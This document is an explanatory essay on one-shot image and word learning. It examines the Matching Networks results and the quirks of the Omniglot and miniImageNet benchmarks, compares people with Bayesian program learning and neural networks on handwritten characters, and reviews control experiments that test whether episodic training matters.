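θ stands for all the weights, T for the distribution from which the program draws tasks, L for the set of classes in one task, S for the support set and B for the batch of queries. E means the average over the random draws. In the giraffe example, the query contributes log 0.33, or −1.1. Guessing would contribute log 0.2, or −1.6, and certainty would contribute 0.

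Label three may mean pianos in one episode and wolves in the next, so the network can't improve by memorising which pictures go with label three. It can only improve by producing embeddings in which pictures of the same class lie close together. A background set of 80 classes also gives about 24 million different groups of five to build episodes from, although they all draw on the same few tens of thousands of pictures.

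Vinyals and colleagues summarise the principle as "test and train conditions must match". It fits Baxter's theory of learning a bias from related tasks, and it has the same limit. They consider it obvious that "the model will not work" as new tasks move far from those used in training.

### The scores and the labelled pictures behind them

The image experiments used Lake and colleagues' Omniglot characters and the ImageNet photographs described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). The table gives the accuracy with one labelled example per new class. "Ordinary features" are the embeddings of a network trained in the usual way to sort images into the background classes. The program then compared these embeddings by nearest neighbour.

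| Test | Labelled background set | Raw pixels | Ordinary features | Matching Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, 5-way | 96,000 drawings, 4,800 classes | 41.7% | 80.0% | 98.1% |
| Omniglot, 20-way | the same | 26.7% | 69.5% | 93.8% |
| miniImageNet, 5-way | 48,000 photographs, 80 classes | 23.0% | 36.6% | 46.6% |
| ImageNet, random classes held out, 5-way | about 1.1 million photographs, 882 classes | 42.0% | 87.6% | 93.2% |
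| ImageNet, dogs held out, 5-way | about 1.1 million photographs, 882 classes | 41.4% | 59.8% | 58.8% |

Random guessing scores 20% in the 5-way tests and 5% in the 20-way test. The best of four versions scored 46.6% on miniImageNet, and the simplest scored 41.2%.

### Handwritten characters

Vinyals and colleagues trained the program on 1,200 of Omniglot's 1,623 characters and kept the other 423 for testing. At 20 drawings per character, that gives 24,000 training images. They also rotated each drawing by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and counted each rotated character as a new class, which quadrupled the training set to 4,800 classes and 96,000 images without any new drawings. However, the program learns less from an "A" on its side than it would from a new letter.

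Some of the new characters came from scripts that were also in the background set. *Meta-Learning for Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Classification* (Ren, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2018) lists the alphabets in this split. The background set includes 41 of the 45 characters of Gurmukhi, a script used for Punjabi, and the other four are in the test. One style of the Syriac script is in the background set and another is in the test. The tests also mixed characters from different alphabets, which is easier than telling apart the characters of one alphabet, according to *The Omniglot challenge* (2019).

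Matching Networks' 98.1% was well above the 80.0% from ordinary features, but other methods came closer. Training a small new final layer on the support set raised the ordinary network to 86.0%. A siamese network, which learns to judge whether two images show the same class, reached 96.7%. Matching Networks had a clearer advantage over the siamese network on the 20-way test, with about half the error rate (6.2% against 12.0%).

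An untrained network also does fairly well on Omniglot. In Ren and colleagues' comparison, nearest-neighbour matching scored 40% on pixels and 60% on the embeddings of a network with random weights. Their trained classifier's features scored 53%, against 80% in the 2016 paper, though their classifier had only a tenth of the labelled images. A good part of the Omniglot score could therefore come from the way such networks process images, which favours local strokes and tolerates small shifts. Baseline scores on this test also depend heavily on who built the baseline.

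Vinyals and colleagues also tested the Omniglot-trained network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Given one example of each of the ten digits, it scored 72%, compared with 70% for the siamese network and 63% for ordinary features. The change from Omniglot is mild, since digits are also pen strokes on a plain background, but the network did much worse choosing among ten digits than among twenty Omniglot characters.

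### miniImageNet

Running experiments on all of ImageNet takes a lot of computing, so Vinyals and colleagues made a smaller set called miniImageNet, which fits in a computer's memory. They picked 100 ImageNet classes at random and used 600 photographs from each, at 84 by 84 pixels. They trained the network on 80 classes and tested it on the other 20.

"Matching Networks for One Shot Learning" used the first 80 classes on its miniImageNet list for training and the last 20 for testing. The list follows ImageNet's catalogue numbers, which put animals first, so about half of the training classes are animals and none of the test classes are. The test classes include shopping carts, trombones and pineapples. The original version of miniImageNet, the best-known benchmark to come out of the paper, therefore did not test whether a network can learn a new animal from one picture.

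Some test classes are closely related to classes in the background set. For example, rugby ball is a training class and tennis ball is a test class.

The best score, 46.6%, is well above guessing. After the correction for guessing used in the experiments on children, it is equivalent to knowing the answer about a third of the time and guessing otherwise. A parent wouldn't say that a child who named new things that accurately had learned them from one picture. With five examples per class, the same version scored 60.0%.

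These scores are hard to compare with later ones because most later work uses a different miniImageNet. Snell and colleagues adopted the 100 classes that Ravi and Larochelle had chosen, with 64 for training, 16 for tuning and 20 for testing. On those classes, the best score quoted for Matching Networks without adjustment on the support set is about 43.6%. Oreshkin and colleagues list the original 46.6% alongside the scores of later methods, although their own experiments used Ravi and Larochelle's classes. The newer set also has closely related classes in training and test. Ren and colleagues point out that it has pipe organs in training and electric guitars in the test, and they built a larger set that keeps whole categories, such as musical instruments, in either training or test.

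### Random classes and dogs

The full ImageNet experiments are the most informative because they tested the same system twice, varying how similar the new classes were to the training classes. In the first test, Vinyals and colleagues removed 118 of the 1,000 classes at random, trained on the other 882 and tested on the 118. In the second, they removed all 118 dog classes and tested on dogs. ImageNet has about 1,280 photographs per class, so each training set had about 1.1 million labelled photographs.

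The network also started as Inception, a strong image classifier that had already learned the 882 background classes in the usual way, from more than a thousand examples of each. It then trained further on random 5-way 1-shot episodes. It had therefore gone through the slow learning criticized in the paper's introduction before it could learn a class from one picture.

On the random classes, Matching Networks scored 93.2% and Inception's own features scored 87.6%, so the extra training removed almost half of the errors. On dogs, the extra training brought no measured gain: Matching Networks scored 58.8% and Inception's features scored 59.8%. The paper gives no margins of error, so the one-point loss may be noise.

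Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the problem was the training episodes, which drew classes at random. The network therefore mostly practised telling unlike things apart, whereas every dog task consists of five similar animals. They expected that training on groups of similar classes would help. Random sampling could well explain why the extra training added nothing. But it can't explain most of the fall, because accuracy with Inception's features, which were trained without episodes, also dropped by almost 28 points.

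Two other differences between the tests could account for that drop. Five dogs are harder to tell apart than five random things, and the classes the network had trained on were also different. The published class lists show that about a dozen of the 118 random classes were dog breeds, and the network had trained on about a hundred other breeds. In the dog test it had trained on wolves and foxes but no dogs. The experiment changed both at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Testing five new breeds on a network that had trained on other breeds would have separated the two effects. The photographs contain enough information to tell the breeds apart, since a version of Inception trained on all 1,000 classes got about 99% on the same dog tasks.

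MIT Technology Review's *Machines Can Now Recognize Something After Seeing It Once* misreported this result, saying that the algorithm recognised dogs almost as accurately as "a conventional data-hungry system" after seeing one example. The system with the similar score was presumably Inception's features, which were also trained without dogs and given the same single example. The system that had learned from many pictures of dogs scored 40 points higher. The article does mention that the software needs several hundred categories of images first, but the headline makes this easy to overlook.

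The absolute ImageNet scores are also a little uncertain. Raw pixels scored 42% on the full-size test and 23% on miniImageNet, although both sets of photographs come from the same collection. When Ren and colleagues matched raw pixels on miniImageNet and on a subset of 608 ImageNet classes, they got about 27% on both. Vinyals and colleagues don't explain the 42%, and whatever produced it, such as the way they prepared the images, may have raised the other scores too. Their paper reports an improvement on ImageNet from 87.6% to 93.2%, but the abstract on the conference's website gives 82.2% to 87.8%. The gain is 5.6 points in both, so the comparison between the methods looks more reliable than the absolute numbers.

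### One sentence with a missing word

The last experiment used the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences annotated by linguists. The program got five sentences, each with a different word replaced by a label from one to five. It then had to choose which of the five missing words belonged in the blank in a sixth sentence. In an example from Vinyals and colleagues, one of the five sentences says that a company promised to pay its creditors so many cents on the blank, and the sixth says that in New York trading the blank was quoted at so many marks. The missing word is "dollar" in both, but the program is not given that word.

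Training used 9,000 words and testing used 1,000 others. With one sentence per word, Matching Networks scored 32.4%, compared with 20% for guessing. The score rose to 36.1% with two sentences and 38.2% with three. An ordinary language model, which chose among the five actual words after training on all of them, scored 72.8%.

The language model had seen "dollar" in many sentences and could judge whether it fitted, so Vinyals and colleagues treat its score as an upper bound, and the gap doesn't measure how much worse one-shot learning is. The two sentences in a pair also share only the missing word, and one sentence about creditors gives little evidence of where else "dollar" may appear. A reader could guess the missing words, but only from what they already know about English. I suspect a child who heard a new word in one such sentence, with nothing to look at, would not get far either. The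 experiment tested no other one-shot method, so it's hard to say whether 32.4% is poor or about what one sentence allows.

### The reviewers' doubts

The conference published the six anonymous reviews of the paper by Vinyals and colleagues. Most reviewers liked the idea, and several called it simple and interesting. Their doubts were mainly about what the experiments could prove.

Reviewer 1 noted that many of the tasks were new, which made it "very hard for me to assess the actual (empirical) progress". A score on a new benchmark is hard to interpret until other people have tried to beat it. Reviewer 2, who claimed expert knowledge, found it strange that the siamese network appeared in the Omniglot results but not in the ImageNet ones. It was the strongest rival on Omniglot, and without it the ImageNet tables compare Matching Networks only with raw pixels and with networks not trained for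 the task. Reviewer 3 asked for at least one other one-shot method in the language experiment and asked how the order of the support set affected the results.

Reviewer 6 asked which part of the system was responsible for its performance, and requested tests of similar networks that use attention without reading the support set as a sequence. The paper partly answers this by comparing versions with and without full context embeddings. It doesn't isolate the effect of training in episodes, because the baseline classifier, which was trained without them, also had a different training objective. A later study, *On Episodes, Prototypical Networks, and Few-shot Learning* (2020), found that a related training method without episodes did better than the episodic ones on miniImageNet.

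Reviewer 5, another expert, made the criticism closest to the giraffe claim, calling it "one of the most unsatisfying things" that the model would fail when training and test tasks differ significantly. The reviewer wanted more tests like the one on dogs. Reviewer 4 called the paper "preliminary work", mainly because the method becomes slow with a large support set, but was the least confident of the six reviewers.

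Reviewer 3, who had also read the version of the paper posted online, asked Vinyals and colleagues to move the model description from its appendix into the main text. In the published version, they moved the description of the query's embedding. Neither version has a harder test of transfer than the one on dog classes.

### The giraffe claim and the paper's own baselines

The results for ordinary features are the most relevant to the claim that deep learning systems need "hundreds or thousands" of examples. Inception, a standard deep learning system with no special training for one-shot tasks, got 87.6% on new ImageNet classes by comparing embeddings after one labelled picture of each class. On Omniglot the ordinary network got 80.0%. So by the paper's measurements, the best networks of 2016 did not need hundreds of examples to pick out a new class from five, provided they had learned similar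 classes first. The claim was fair for a network that starts from random weights, or for one that must add a new class by slowly adjusting its weights.

In all three tests, most of the improvement over raw pixels came from earlier training on labelled pictures of other classes, whichever method followed it. Ordinary features account for 46 of the 51 points that separate Matching Networks from raw pixels on the random ImageNet classes, 38 of 56 on 5-way Omniglot, and 14 of 24 on miniImageNet. The rest came from episodes, context and adjustment on the support set. These shares are approximate because the Omniglot baselines vary so much between laboratories.

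The photograph experiments still used 600 or about 1,280 labelled pictures of each background class. Omniglot had only 20 drawings per character, but many more classes. This is the exchange that Baxter's bound describes, in which the model learns its embedding from thousands of labelled pictures of other classes and then needs fewer of a new one.

The dog experiment is a better guide to a child's situation than the 93.2% score. A child who knows horses, cows and deer and learns "giraffe" is in a position rather like the network's on the random classes, as long as the child only has to tell a giraffe from a flamingo. Telling a giraffe from an okapi is more like the dog task, where the network's accuracy fell to below 60%. No people took part in any of these experiments, so the scores show how well a prepared network can do with one example but not whether it does better or worse than a person.

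The neuroscientist Sam Gershman raised a different doubt in MIT Technology Review. Like Lake and colleagues, he used the example of the Segway to argue that people generally learn by understanding the parts of what they see. He added that this may take some common-sense knowledge of the world. Matching Networks compare whole embeddings, and none of the 2016 tests could show whether a network had picked out parts.

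## People and machines on the same handwritten characters

In 2015, Lake and colleagues compared people with a program that, unlike Matching Networks, breaks images into parts. Both had to learn new characters from Omniglot, the collection that Vinyals and colleagues also used. Lake and colleagues took the printed characters from omniglot.com, an online encyclopedia of writing systems, and paid people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to copy them with a mouse or trackpad. The alphabets include Greek, Hebrew and Korean as well as invented ones, such as the script from the television series *Futurama*. For each drawing, Omniglot has the finished image and a recording of the movements that produced it.

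### Twenty characters from one alphabet

Lake and colleagues used 30 alphabets, with 964 characters, as the background set and kept the other 20, with 659 characters, for testing. The classification test uses ten of those 20 alphabets. Each trial presents one drawing of a new character, and the task is to find the same character among 20 drawings by someone else, all from the same alphabet. Random guessing is wrong 95% of the time. Characters in one alphabet often share strokes and proportions, as b, d, p and q do, so the task requires fine distinctions, like telling dog breeds apart.

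Forty adults in the United States each did one trial from every alphabet, so nobody saw a character twice. They chose wrongly in 18 of 400 trials (4.5%). Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum later called this an upper bound on human error, because the participants answered quickly and had no reward for accuracy.

A very simple program gives a sense of how hard the test is. It compares two images by how far the ink in one lies from the nearest ink in the other. It has this sensible built-in bias but learns nothing from the background set, and it made errors on 38.8% of trials, compared with 95% for guessing. *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for True One-Shot Concept Learning* (2024) describes a more elaborate version of the idea, in which a program represents the ink in each image as a set of overlapping blobs, treats each blob as a part of the character, and compares the characters by their parts.

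### A program that works out how someone drew a character

Lake and colleagues' own method, Bayesian program learning, represents a character as a short procedure for drawing it. To invent a character, the program first picks a number of strokes, where a stroke is everything between putting the pen down and lifting it. It builds each stroke from simple movements in a library, and the choice of each movement depends on the one before. It then decides where the stroke begins: at the start of an earlier stroke, at its end, somewhere along it, or in a place of its own. The probability of the whole character is

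P(ψ) = P(k) · ∏ᵢ P(Sᵢ) · P(Rᵢ | S₁, …, Sᵢ₋₁)

where ψ is the character, k is the number of strokes, Sᵢ is the i-th stroke and Rᵢ is its relation to the earlier ones. For the letter T, k is 2, S₁ is the crossbar, S₂ is the stem, and R₂ says that the stem begins partway along the crossbar.

No two people draw a T exactly the same way. To imitate this variation, the program makes small random changes to the shape, size and position of the strokes, shifts and rescales the whole character, and turns the pen's path into ink.

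Lake and colleagues estimated the probabilities from the background alphabets. According to the supplement to their paper, they cut the recorded pen movements into about 55,000 pieces and grouped these into a library of 1,250 basic movements. They also estimated that a stroke begins along an earlier one about half the time, and they fitted the model to different drawings of the same character to measure how much strokes usually vary. A single drawing of a T can't show how much Ts vary, so the learner has to get this from other characters.

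Given one image of a new character, the program has to infer the strokes from the ink. It thins the ink to lines one pixel wide and marks the points where lines end or fork. A simulated pen then traces the lines many times at random. The pen tends to go straight on at a fork, but it sometimes lifts off and starts elsewhere. The program scores the resulting procedures with the prior, keeps the most promising ones and adjusts them to fit the image more closely.

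To decide whether a test image shows the same character, the program takes its five best procedures for the known image and bends them to fit the test image. Bending a stroke more than people normally do lowers the score. In one example, the matching image scored −646 and two others scored −1,276 and −1,794. These are logarithms of probabilities, so the score closest to zero wins. The program also does the comparison in reverse and chooses the character c that maximises

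log [ P(I_T | I_c) · P(I_c | I_T) / P(I_c) ]

where I_T is the test image and I_c is the single drawing of character c. With exact calculations the reverse comparison would add nothing, but the program only approximates the probabilities, and using both directions worked better in pilot tests.

The program's error rate was 3.3%, or 13 errors in 400 trials. People made 18 errors, and chance could easily produce a difference of five, so the program matched people rather than beating them. An ordinary convolutional network trained on the same characters had an error rate of 13.5%. A siamese network had an error rate of 8.0%, with the help of distorted copies of the drawings and ten extra alphabets for tuning.

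Lake and colleagues then disabled parts of the program. Its error rate rose to 11.0% when they tripled the variation it expected between drawings, and to 14.0% when they made it treat every character as one continuous line. Both the learned prior and the division into strokes therefore contributed to its accuracy.

The comparison with the networks was uneven, however. *Attentive Recurrent Comparators* (2017) points out that the program learns from recordings of pen strokes, whereas the networks had only images. The program's designers also built in knowledge of what a stroke is and how strokes can join, which the networks lacked. This matters less for the comparison with people, who also know how writing works and had presumably been writing letters since childhood.

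To see how much the background set mattered, Lake and colleagues retrained the program on only five alphabets, using two different selections of about 150 characters each. Its error rates were 4.3% and 4.0%, compared with 24.0% and 22.3% for the ordinary network. Much of the program's ability must come from what its designers built into it, because its performance fell so little when five-sixths of the background alphabets were removed.

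### Why the 2016 scores looked so good

Matching Networks' error rate of 6.2% on 20 characters is not directly comparable to the human 4.5%, because it comes from the 2016 test, which mixed alphabets and used rotated background characters. In *The Omniglot challenge*, a 2019 progress report, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum measured how much such changes reduce error.

Lake and colleagues used prototypical networks, Snell and colleagues' method, which compares a query with the average embedding of each class. With one example there is nothing to average, so the method differs from Matching Networks only in how it measures distance. Its published error rate on the 2016 version of the test was 4.0%. When Lake and colleagues retrained it for the original test, its error rate was 13.7%, about three times that of people. With rotated characters added to the background set, the rate fell to 6.0%.

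Most of the gap therefore came from the additional classes. About eight of the ten points disappeared when the network trained with rotated characters, and at most two came from other differences, including the mixing of alphabets. These shares are rough because the rotated version also used harder training episodes, with 60 characters at a time rather than 20.

With five background alphabets and no rotations, the prototypical network's error rates were 30.8% and 29.3%, compared with about 4% for the program. Lake and colleagues consider this setting more human-like, since most people learn to read and write only one or a few alphabets. They accept distorted copies of the drawings as a rough substitute for people's existing visual knowledge of shapes, but they object to creating new background classes by rotating characters.

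Five alphabets is a fair estimate of how much people have read, but it leaves out nearly all their other visual experience. An adult has spent decades looking at edges, corners and crossing lines, while a network trained on 150 characters starts with none of that experience. The five-alphabet test therefore measures how well a learner copes with little experience of any kind, so it is not quite an equal comparison with people.

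### The networks' reply

Some networks have since done well on the original test, and the most successful process two drawings together instead of embedding each separately. In *Local Contrast Learning*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) stacked the query and one candidate into a single input. A 122-layer network turned this input into 64 numbers describing the difference between the two drawings, and a final layer compared the differences for all 20 candidates and picked the best match. Pairs are harder to memorise than single drawings, because a thousand drawings make 999,000 ordered pairs.

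Polis and Ilin (2021), in *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification*, built a smaller network around the same idea. It divides each image into a 16-by-16 grid, relates the squares within each image to one another, and then relates the squares of one image to those of the other. It does this twice and produces a score between 0 and 1 for whether the two images show the same character. Judging by its pattern of connections, the network seems to match corresponding strokes, although it was given no information about strokes.

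The table gives error rates on the original test, with each trial answered separately. The figures for five alphabets are averages over the two selections.

| Learner | 30 alphabets | 30 alphabets plus rotations | 5 alphabets | 5 alphabets plus rotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian program learning | 3.3% | – | 4.2% | – |
| Ordinary network from 2015 | 13.5% | – | 23.2% | – |
| Prototypical networks | 13.7% | 6.0% | 30.1% | – |
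| Xu and colleagues | – | 1.1% | – | 1.1% |
| Polis and Ilin | 2.5% | 1.8% | 21% | 4.9% |

Polis and Ilin's network got 97.5% of the trials right without any rotated characters. That is ten errors in 400, compared with 13 for the program and 18 for people. A network can therefore reach human accuracy on this test without pen recordings or a built-in theory of handwriting.

With five alphabets and no rotations, however, the network got only 79% right. Adding rotations raised this to 95.1%, about as good as people. Polis and Ilin used ten other alphabets to decide when to stop training, so even this network needed more than five.

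They also trained a version on the pen recordings, as sequences of points, and it did worse than the version trained on images. With five alphabets and no rotations, the pen version got under 45% right. So the recordings alone don't explain why Bayesian program learning works so well with little background. A more likely explanation is its built-in knowledge of how strokes make up a character.

Xu and colleagues' result is harder to dismiss. Their network made hardly any errors after training on five alphabets and their rotations. When it was trained on only 60 characters, two from each of the 30 background alphabets, its error rate was still only 2.0%. But they don't describe a separate set of characters for choosing the network's settings, so they may have tuned it partly to the test. Their comparison also looks too harsh on Matching Networks, which got only about 47% of trials right after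 training on five alphabets. Lake and colleagues got about 70% right with the very similar prototypical network, even without rotations.

All of these networks learned from labelled background characters, but Kowadlo, Ahmed and Rawlinson (2019), in *AHA! an 'Artificial Hippocampal Algorithm' for Episodic Machine Learning*, trained theirs without labels. They combined a network that slowly learns common visual features with a fast memory modelled on the hippocampus, a part of the brain that helps to store new experiences. The fast memory receives the 20 new characters once and then has to retrieve the right one for each query. The results were comparable to those of conventional networks.

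Kowadlo and colleagues also extended the giraffe example. A child who sees a photograph of a giraffe with a birthmark on its ear can recognise other giraffes and also pick out that particular one later. Their tests therefore include recognising a specific drawing as well as its class, sometimes with part of the image hidden.

### Answering twenty questions at once

Polis and Ilin also report a perfect score, 400 out of 400, but for an easier task. The test comes in groups of 20 queries that share the same 20 candidates, and each candidate is the right answer exactly once. A program that knows this can match all 20 queries at once. It chooses the pairing π that gives the highest total score:

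π* = argmax_π Σᵢ s(qᵢ, x_π(i))

Here qᵢ is the i-th query, x_π(i) is the candidate paired with it, and s is the network's score for the two. Suppose that there are only two queries and two candidates, with these invented scores:

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Query 2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

If the program classifies the queries separately, it answers A both times and must get one wrong. If it classifies them together, pairing query 1 with A and query 2 with B totals 1.5, while the opposite pairing totals 0.9. The program therefore changes its second answer to B, although the second drawing is the same.

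People do the same in school matching exercises, where someone who is sure of 19 answers can work out the twentieth by elimination. Toddlers found the "cheem" in a similar way. But recognising one new thing is a different task. Lake and colleagues' participants did one trial per alphabet, so they couldn't use elimination across trials, and a child at the zoo can't assume that the next animal belongs to a different species from the last.

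Joint matching corrected all ten of the network's errors. With five alphabets and rotations, it raised accuracy from 95.1% to 98.5%, but without rotations only from 79% to 81.4%, probably because elimination needs scores that are already mostly reliable. The lowest error rate in the 2019 progress report, 1.5% for the network from *Attentive Recurrent Comparators*, also comes from joint matching. Polis and Ilin's table shows that the network had an error rate of 2.25% without it.

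### Scores in 2026

Most recent work uses the easier kind of test that Vinyals and colleagues introduced, which leaves little room for improvement. In *A Novel Lightweight Multi-Scale Branching Encoder for Few-Shot Image Classification*, Malo, Falcão and Najman (2026) compare their small network with earlier ones. With one example per class, the best published results they cite are 99.9% for five characters and 98.7% for 20, both from a 2022 method and above Matching Networks' scores. Malo and colleagues' own network reaches 99.2% and 96.8%, and they cite recent studies that describe Omniglot as saturated.

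Errors return when a network has more characters to choose from. When Malo and colleagues tested their network on 60 characters at a time, its accuracy with one example was between 85% and 88%, depending on how they had trained it. Prototypical networks scored between 80% and 83%. Even these figures may be of little use for comparing machines with people, because there is no human score for 60 characters.

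Researchers also continue to change the test. *Where to Bind Matters* (2026) pools the background and test alphabets and re-splits their characters into 1,298 for training, 163 for tuning and 162 for testing. It also mirrors some training drawings without changing their labels, which would teach a network to treat b and d as the same letter. A score under these rules can't be compared with the human error rate of 4.5%.

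### Drawing new examples and inventing characters

Classification was only one of five tasks that Lake and colleagues set in 2015, and a single program was to do all of them.

For the drawing task, nine people and the program each drew new versions of a character after seeing one example. Judges then saw the two sets side by side and said which came from the machine. They were right 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and only 3 of 48 judges did reliably better than chance. When Lake and colleagues disabled parts of the program, judges were right more often: 80% of the time when it was set to allow too much variation between drawings, and 65% when it could not combine strokes. Judges were right 59% of the time when they watched films of the drawing process, so the program's order and direction of strokes were less convincing than its finished images.

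In another task, people and the program saw a few characters from a foreign alphabet and invented a new one to go with them. Judges trying to tell the people's characters from the program's were right 49% of the time on average, about what guessing would give. But 10 of the 35 judges scored significantly below chance, so they must have noticed a difference and mistaken the people's characters for the program's. The average therefore makes the two sets of characters look harder to tell apart than they were. Lake and colleagues also acknowledge that the program does not represent symmetry, parallel lines, or optional parts such as the bar through a 7.

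By 2019 no other program had attempted all five tasks. The progress report describes neural networks that could produce new examples of a character, but the examples varied either too much or hardly at all. No one had tested the networks' examples with human judges.

Later work combined the two approaches. *Generating new concepts with hybrid neuro-symbolic models* (2020) compared three neural networks for inventing characters, which differed in how strictly they had to build characters from parts. The strictest network generalised best and produced characters much like human drawings. *Learning Task-General Representations with Generative Neuro-Symbolic Modeling* (2020) applied a single hybrid model to four of the Omniglot tasks: classifying characters, splitting them into strokes, drawing new examples and inventing new characters.

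*Diffusion Models as Artists* (2023) tests image generators based on diffusion, which turn random noise into a picture step by step. It scores drawings made from one example on recognisability, or whether the drawing still belongs to its class, and originality, or how far it departs from the example. A program needs both, because a perfect copy is easy to recognise but shows no understanding of how the class varies. Diffusion models came closer to people than two older kinds of generator did, but they still fell short on recognisability and originality combined.

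The choice of example matters in such comparisons. *Latent Representation Matters* (2024), which also compares people and machines on drawing, gives its models the most typical drawing of each class, chosen from the centre of the cluster. According to the theory of embeddings, this is probably a favourable example. A child's first example may be atypical, such as a purple giraffe in a picture book.

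### Adults who see one shape

Characters are a special case, because adults know letters consist of strokes. *One-shot generalization in humans revealed through a drawing task* (Tiedemann, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2022) used eight abstract shapes that resembled no familiar object. Each had a main body, and most had parts attached to it, such as a spike or a twirl. Seventeen people saw the shapes one at a time and were told to draw 12 new members of each shape's class without copying it, which produced 1,632 drawings.

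Two further groups judged whether the drawings were original and recognisable. One group saw a drawing next to someone else's deliberate copy of the original shape and said which looked more like a copy. They chose the deliberate copy 95% of the time, so the drawings were new. The other group sorted 320 of the drawings into the eight classes and got 86% right, where guessing would give 12.5%. They still got 79% right for the quarter of the drawings least like the original.

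People's drawings had straight or curved edges to match the shape they had been shown, and tended to keep the part that stood out most. To test whether this part determined the class, Tiedemann and colleagues edited the drawings and asked a new group to sort them. When the least distinctive part was replaced with one from another class, the group still sorted 69% of the drawings correctly. When the most distinctive part was replaced, they sorted 32% correctly, and many people put the drawing in the class that the new part came from. Similarly, someone who had seen a single giraffe would probably expect other giraffes to have the same long neck but not the same pose.

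This experiment measures agreement rather than accuracy, because the shapes belong to no real classes. A drawing counts as correct when other people assign it to the shape that inspired it. People could mostly tell which shape had inspired a drawing, so they must have brought similar expectations about which features matter. Tiedemann and colleagues suggest that these expectations may come from how natural objects vary, which would make them a product of earlier experience.

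People may agree less outside the laboratory. The experimenters designed the shapes by hand and gave some of them obvious features like the twirl, which natural objects may lack. Each person also drew from all eight shapes, and may have learned from the earlier ones what made a later one unusual.

Tiedemann and colleagues conclude that people form an internal model of how a class generates its members. The review *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* describes a simpler possibility, in which people learn good visual features over many years and quickly adjust them when they see something new. Such a learner would work much like a nearest-neighbour program on top of a trained network.

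*How well do rudimentary plasticity rules predict adult visual object learning?*, published in 2023, tested that possibility. It paired many trained networks with simple learning rules and compared their accuracy with that of human adults in the same one-shot experiment, on 36 tests of generalisation. The networks generally did worse than people after one example. The best 1% came fairly close to the human pattern of successes and errors, but every model differed from it by more than chance would allow. Because the closeness of the match varied widely between models, this counts against these particular combinations of features and rules more than against the idea itself.

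## Control experiments: did the special training for one-shot tasks matter?

Vinyals and colleagues attributed much of their results to training in episodes, but their experiments didn't isolate its effect. In the next few years, several groups ran the missing controls by training networks on the same background pictures without episodes and then testing them on the same few-shot tasks.

### An ordinary classifier with a new last layer

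The simplest control first trains a network to sort pictures into the background classes in the usual way. It then freezes every layer except the last, which it replaces with a new one fitted to the support set. *A Closer Look at Few-Shot Classification* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) compared this baseline with Matching Networks and three other episodic methods, using the same optimiser and the same random crops, flips and colour changes of the training pictures for all of them.

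Earlier comparisons had trained the baseline without those altered copies, which lowered its accuracy. Adding them raised its score on 5-way miniImageNet tasks from 36.4% to 42.1% with one example per class, and from 54.5% to 62.5% with five. Matching Networks also improved with one example per class, from the 43.6% that Ravi and Larochelle had reported to 48.1%. Chen and colleagues attributed this to multiplying the similarities by a constant before the softmax, a correction that Oreshkin and colleagues had proposed.

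They then repeated the comparison with deeper networks and with a second set of photographs, of 200 bird species. The networks trained on 100 of these species and had to learn 50 others. The table gives the accuracy on 5-way tasks.

| Background pictures → new classes | Examples per class | Baseline, 4 layers | Matching Networks, 4 layers | Baseline, 18 layers | Matching Networks, 18 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
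| General objects → general objects | 1 | 42.1% | 48.1% | 51.8% | 52.9% |
| General objects → general objects | 5 | 62.5% | 63.5% | 74.3% | 68.9% |
| Birds → birds | 1 | 47.1% | 60.5% | 65.5% | 73.5% |
| Birds → birds | 5 | 64.2% | 75.3% | 82.9% | 84.5% |
| General objects → birds | 5 | – | – | 65.6% | 53.1% |

On general objects with one example, the lead of Matching Networks shrank from six points to one, which is within the margin of error. With five examples, the baseline scored higher. But on birds with one example, Matching Networks were still eight points ahead with the 18-layer network and more than five ahead with a 34-layer one. So the usual summary of this paper, that a plain baseline catches up once networks are deep enough, holds much better for five examples than for one.

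Depth may also be only part of the explanation. The 4-layer network received images of 84 by 84 pixels, while the 18-layer network received images of 224 by 224, which have about seven times as many pixels.

Chen and colleagues tested a second version of the baseline. It kept the ordinary training, but its last layer scored each picture by its cosine similarity to one list of weights per class, which pulls the pictures of a class closer together. With four layers, this version scored 48.2% on general objects and 60.5% on birds with one example, the same as Matching Networks. So in a small network, the benefit credited to episodes seems to have come from tighter classes. In the 18-layer network, the cosine version reached only 67.0% on birds, so tighter classes don't explain the lead that remained there.

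The test in the last row of the table comes closest to a change of subject, because the networks trained on general objects and then had to tell bird species apart. The baseline beat Matching Networks by more than 12 points. Chen and colleagues suspected that this was because the baseline adapts to the new classes when it fits a new last layer, whereas Matching Networks only compare embeddings. When they fitted a new last layer to Matching Networks as well, accuracy rose considerably.

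However, they ran this test only with five examples per class. Another of their experiments, which trained on Omniglot characters and tested on digits and English letters, did include the 1-shot case. Matching Networks scored 72.7% and the baseline 63.9% with one example, but they were less than two points apart with five. Chen and colleagues attribute the baseline's weakness to overfitting, because in the character experiments they trained it without altered copies of the drawings. That is plausible, but no result in the paper shows the baseline beating Matching Networks on unfamiliar kinds of image after a single example.

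### One classifier for all the background classes

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification*, made a stronger case against special training with an even simpler method. They trained one network to classify images into all 64 background classes of miniImageNet, then froze it. For each new task, they scaled the embeddings to the same length and fitted a logistic regression, a linear classifier, to the support set. Using a 12-layer network, they scored 62.0% with one example and 79.6% with five, while the best episodic method they list scored 62.6% and 78.6%.

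Self-distillation raised the 1-shot score to 64.8%. In this method, a second copy of the network learns to reproduce both the correct labels and the first copy's probabilities. The probabilities contain information that the labels lack, for example that a white goat looks more like a brown horse than like an airplane.

With one example per class and embeddings of the same length, logistic regression did about as well as finding the nearest stored picture, so it added almost nothing. All the useful learning had happened on the background classes, and adding a new class took little more than storing one list of numbers.

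Tian and colleagues also trained a network on the same classes as separate classification problems that shared an embedding. Its 1-shot score was 58.5%, compared with 62.0% for a network trained on the single 64-way problem. The 64-way problem probably worked better because the network always had to distinguish between similar classes, while a small random task seldom contains two classes that look alike.

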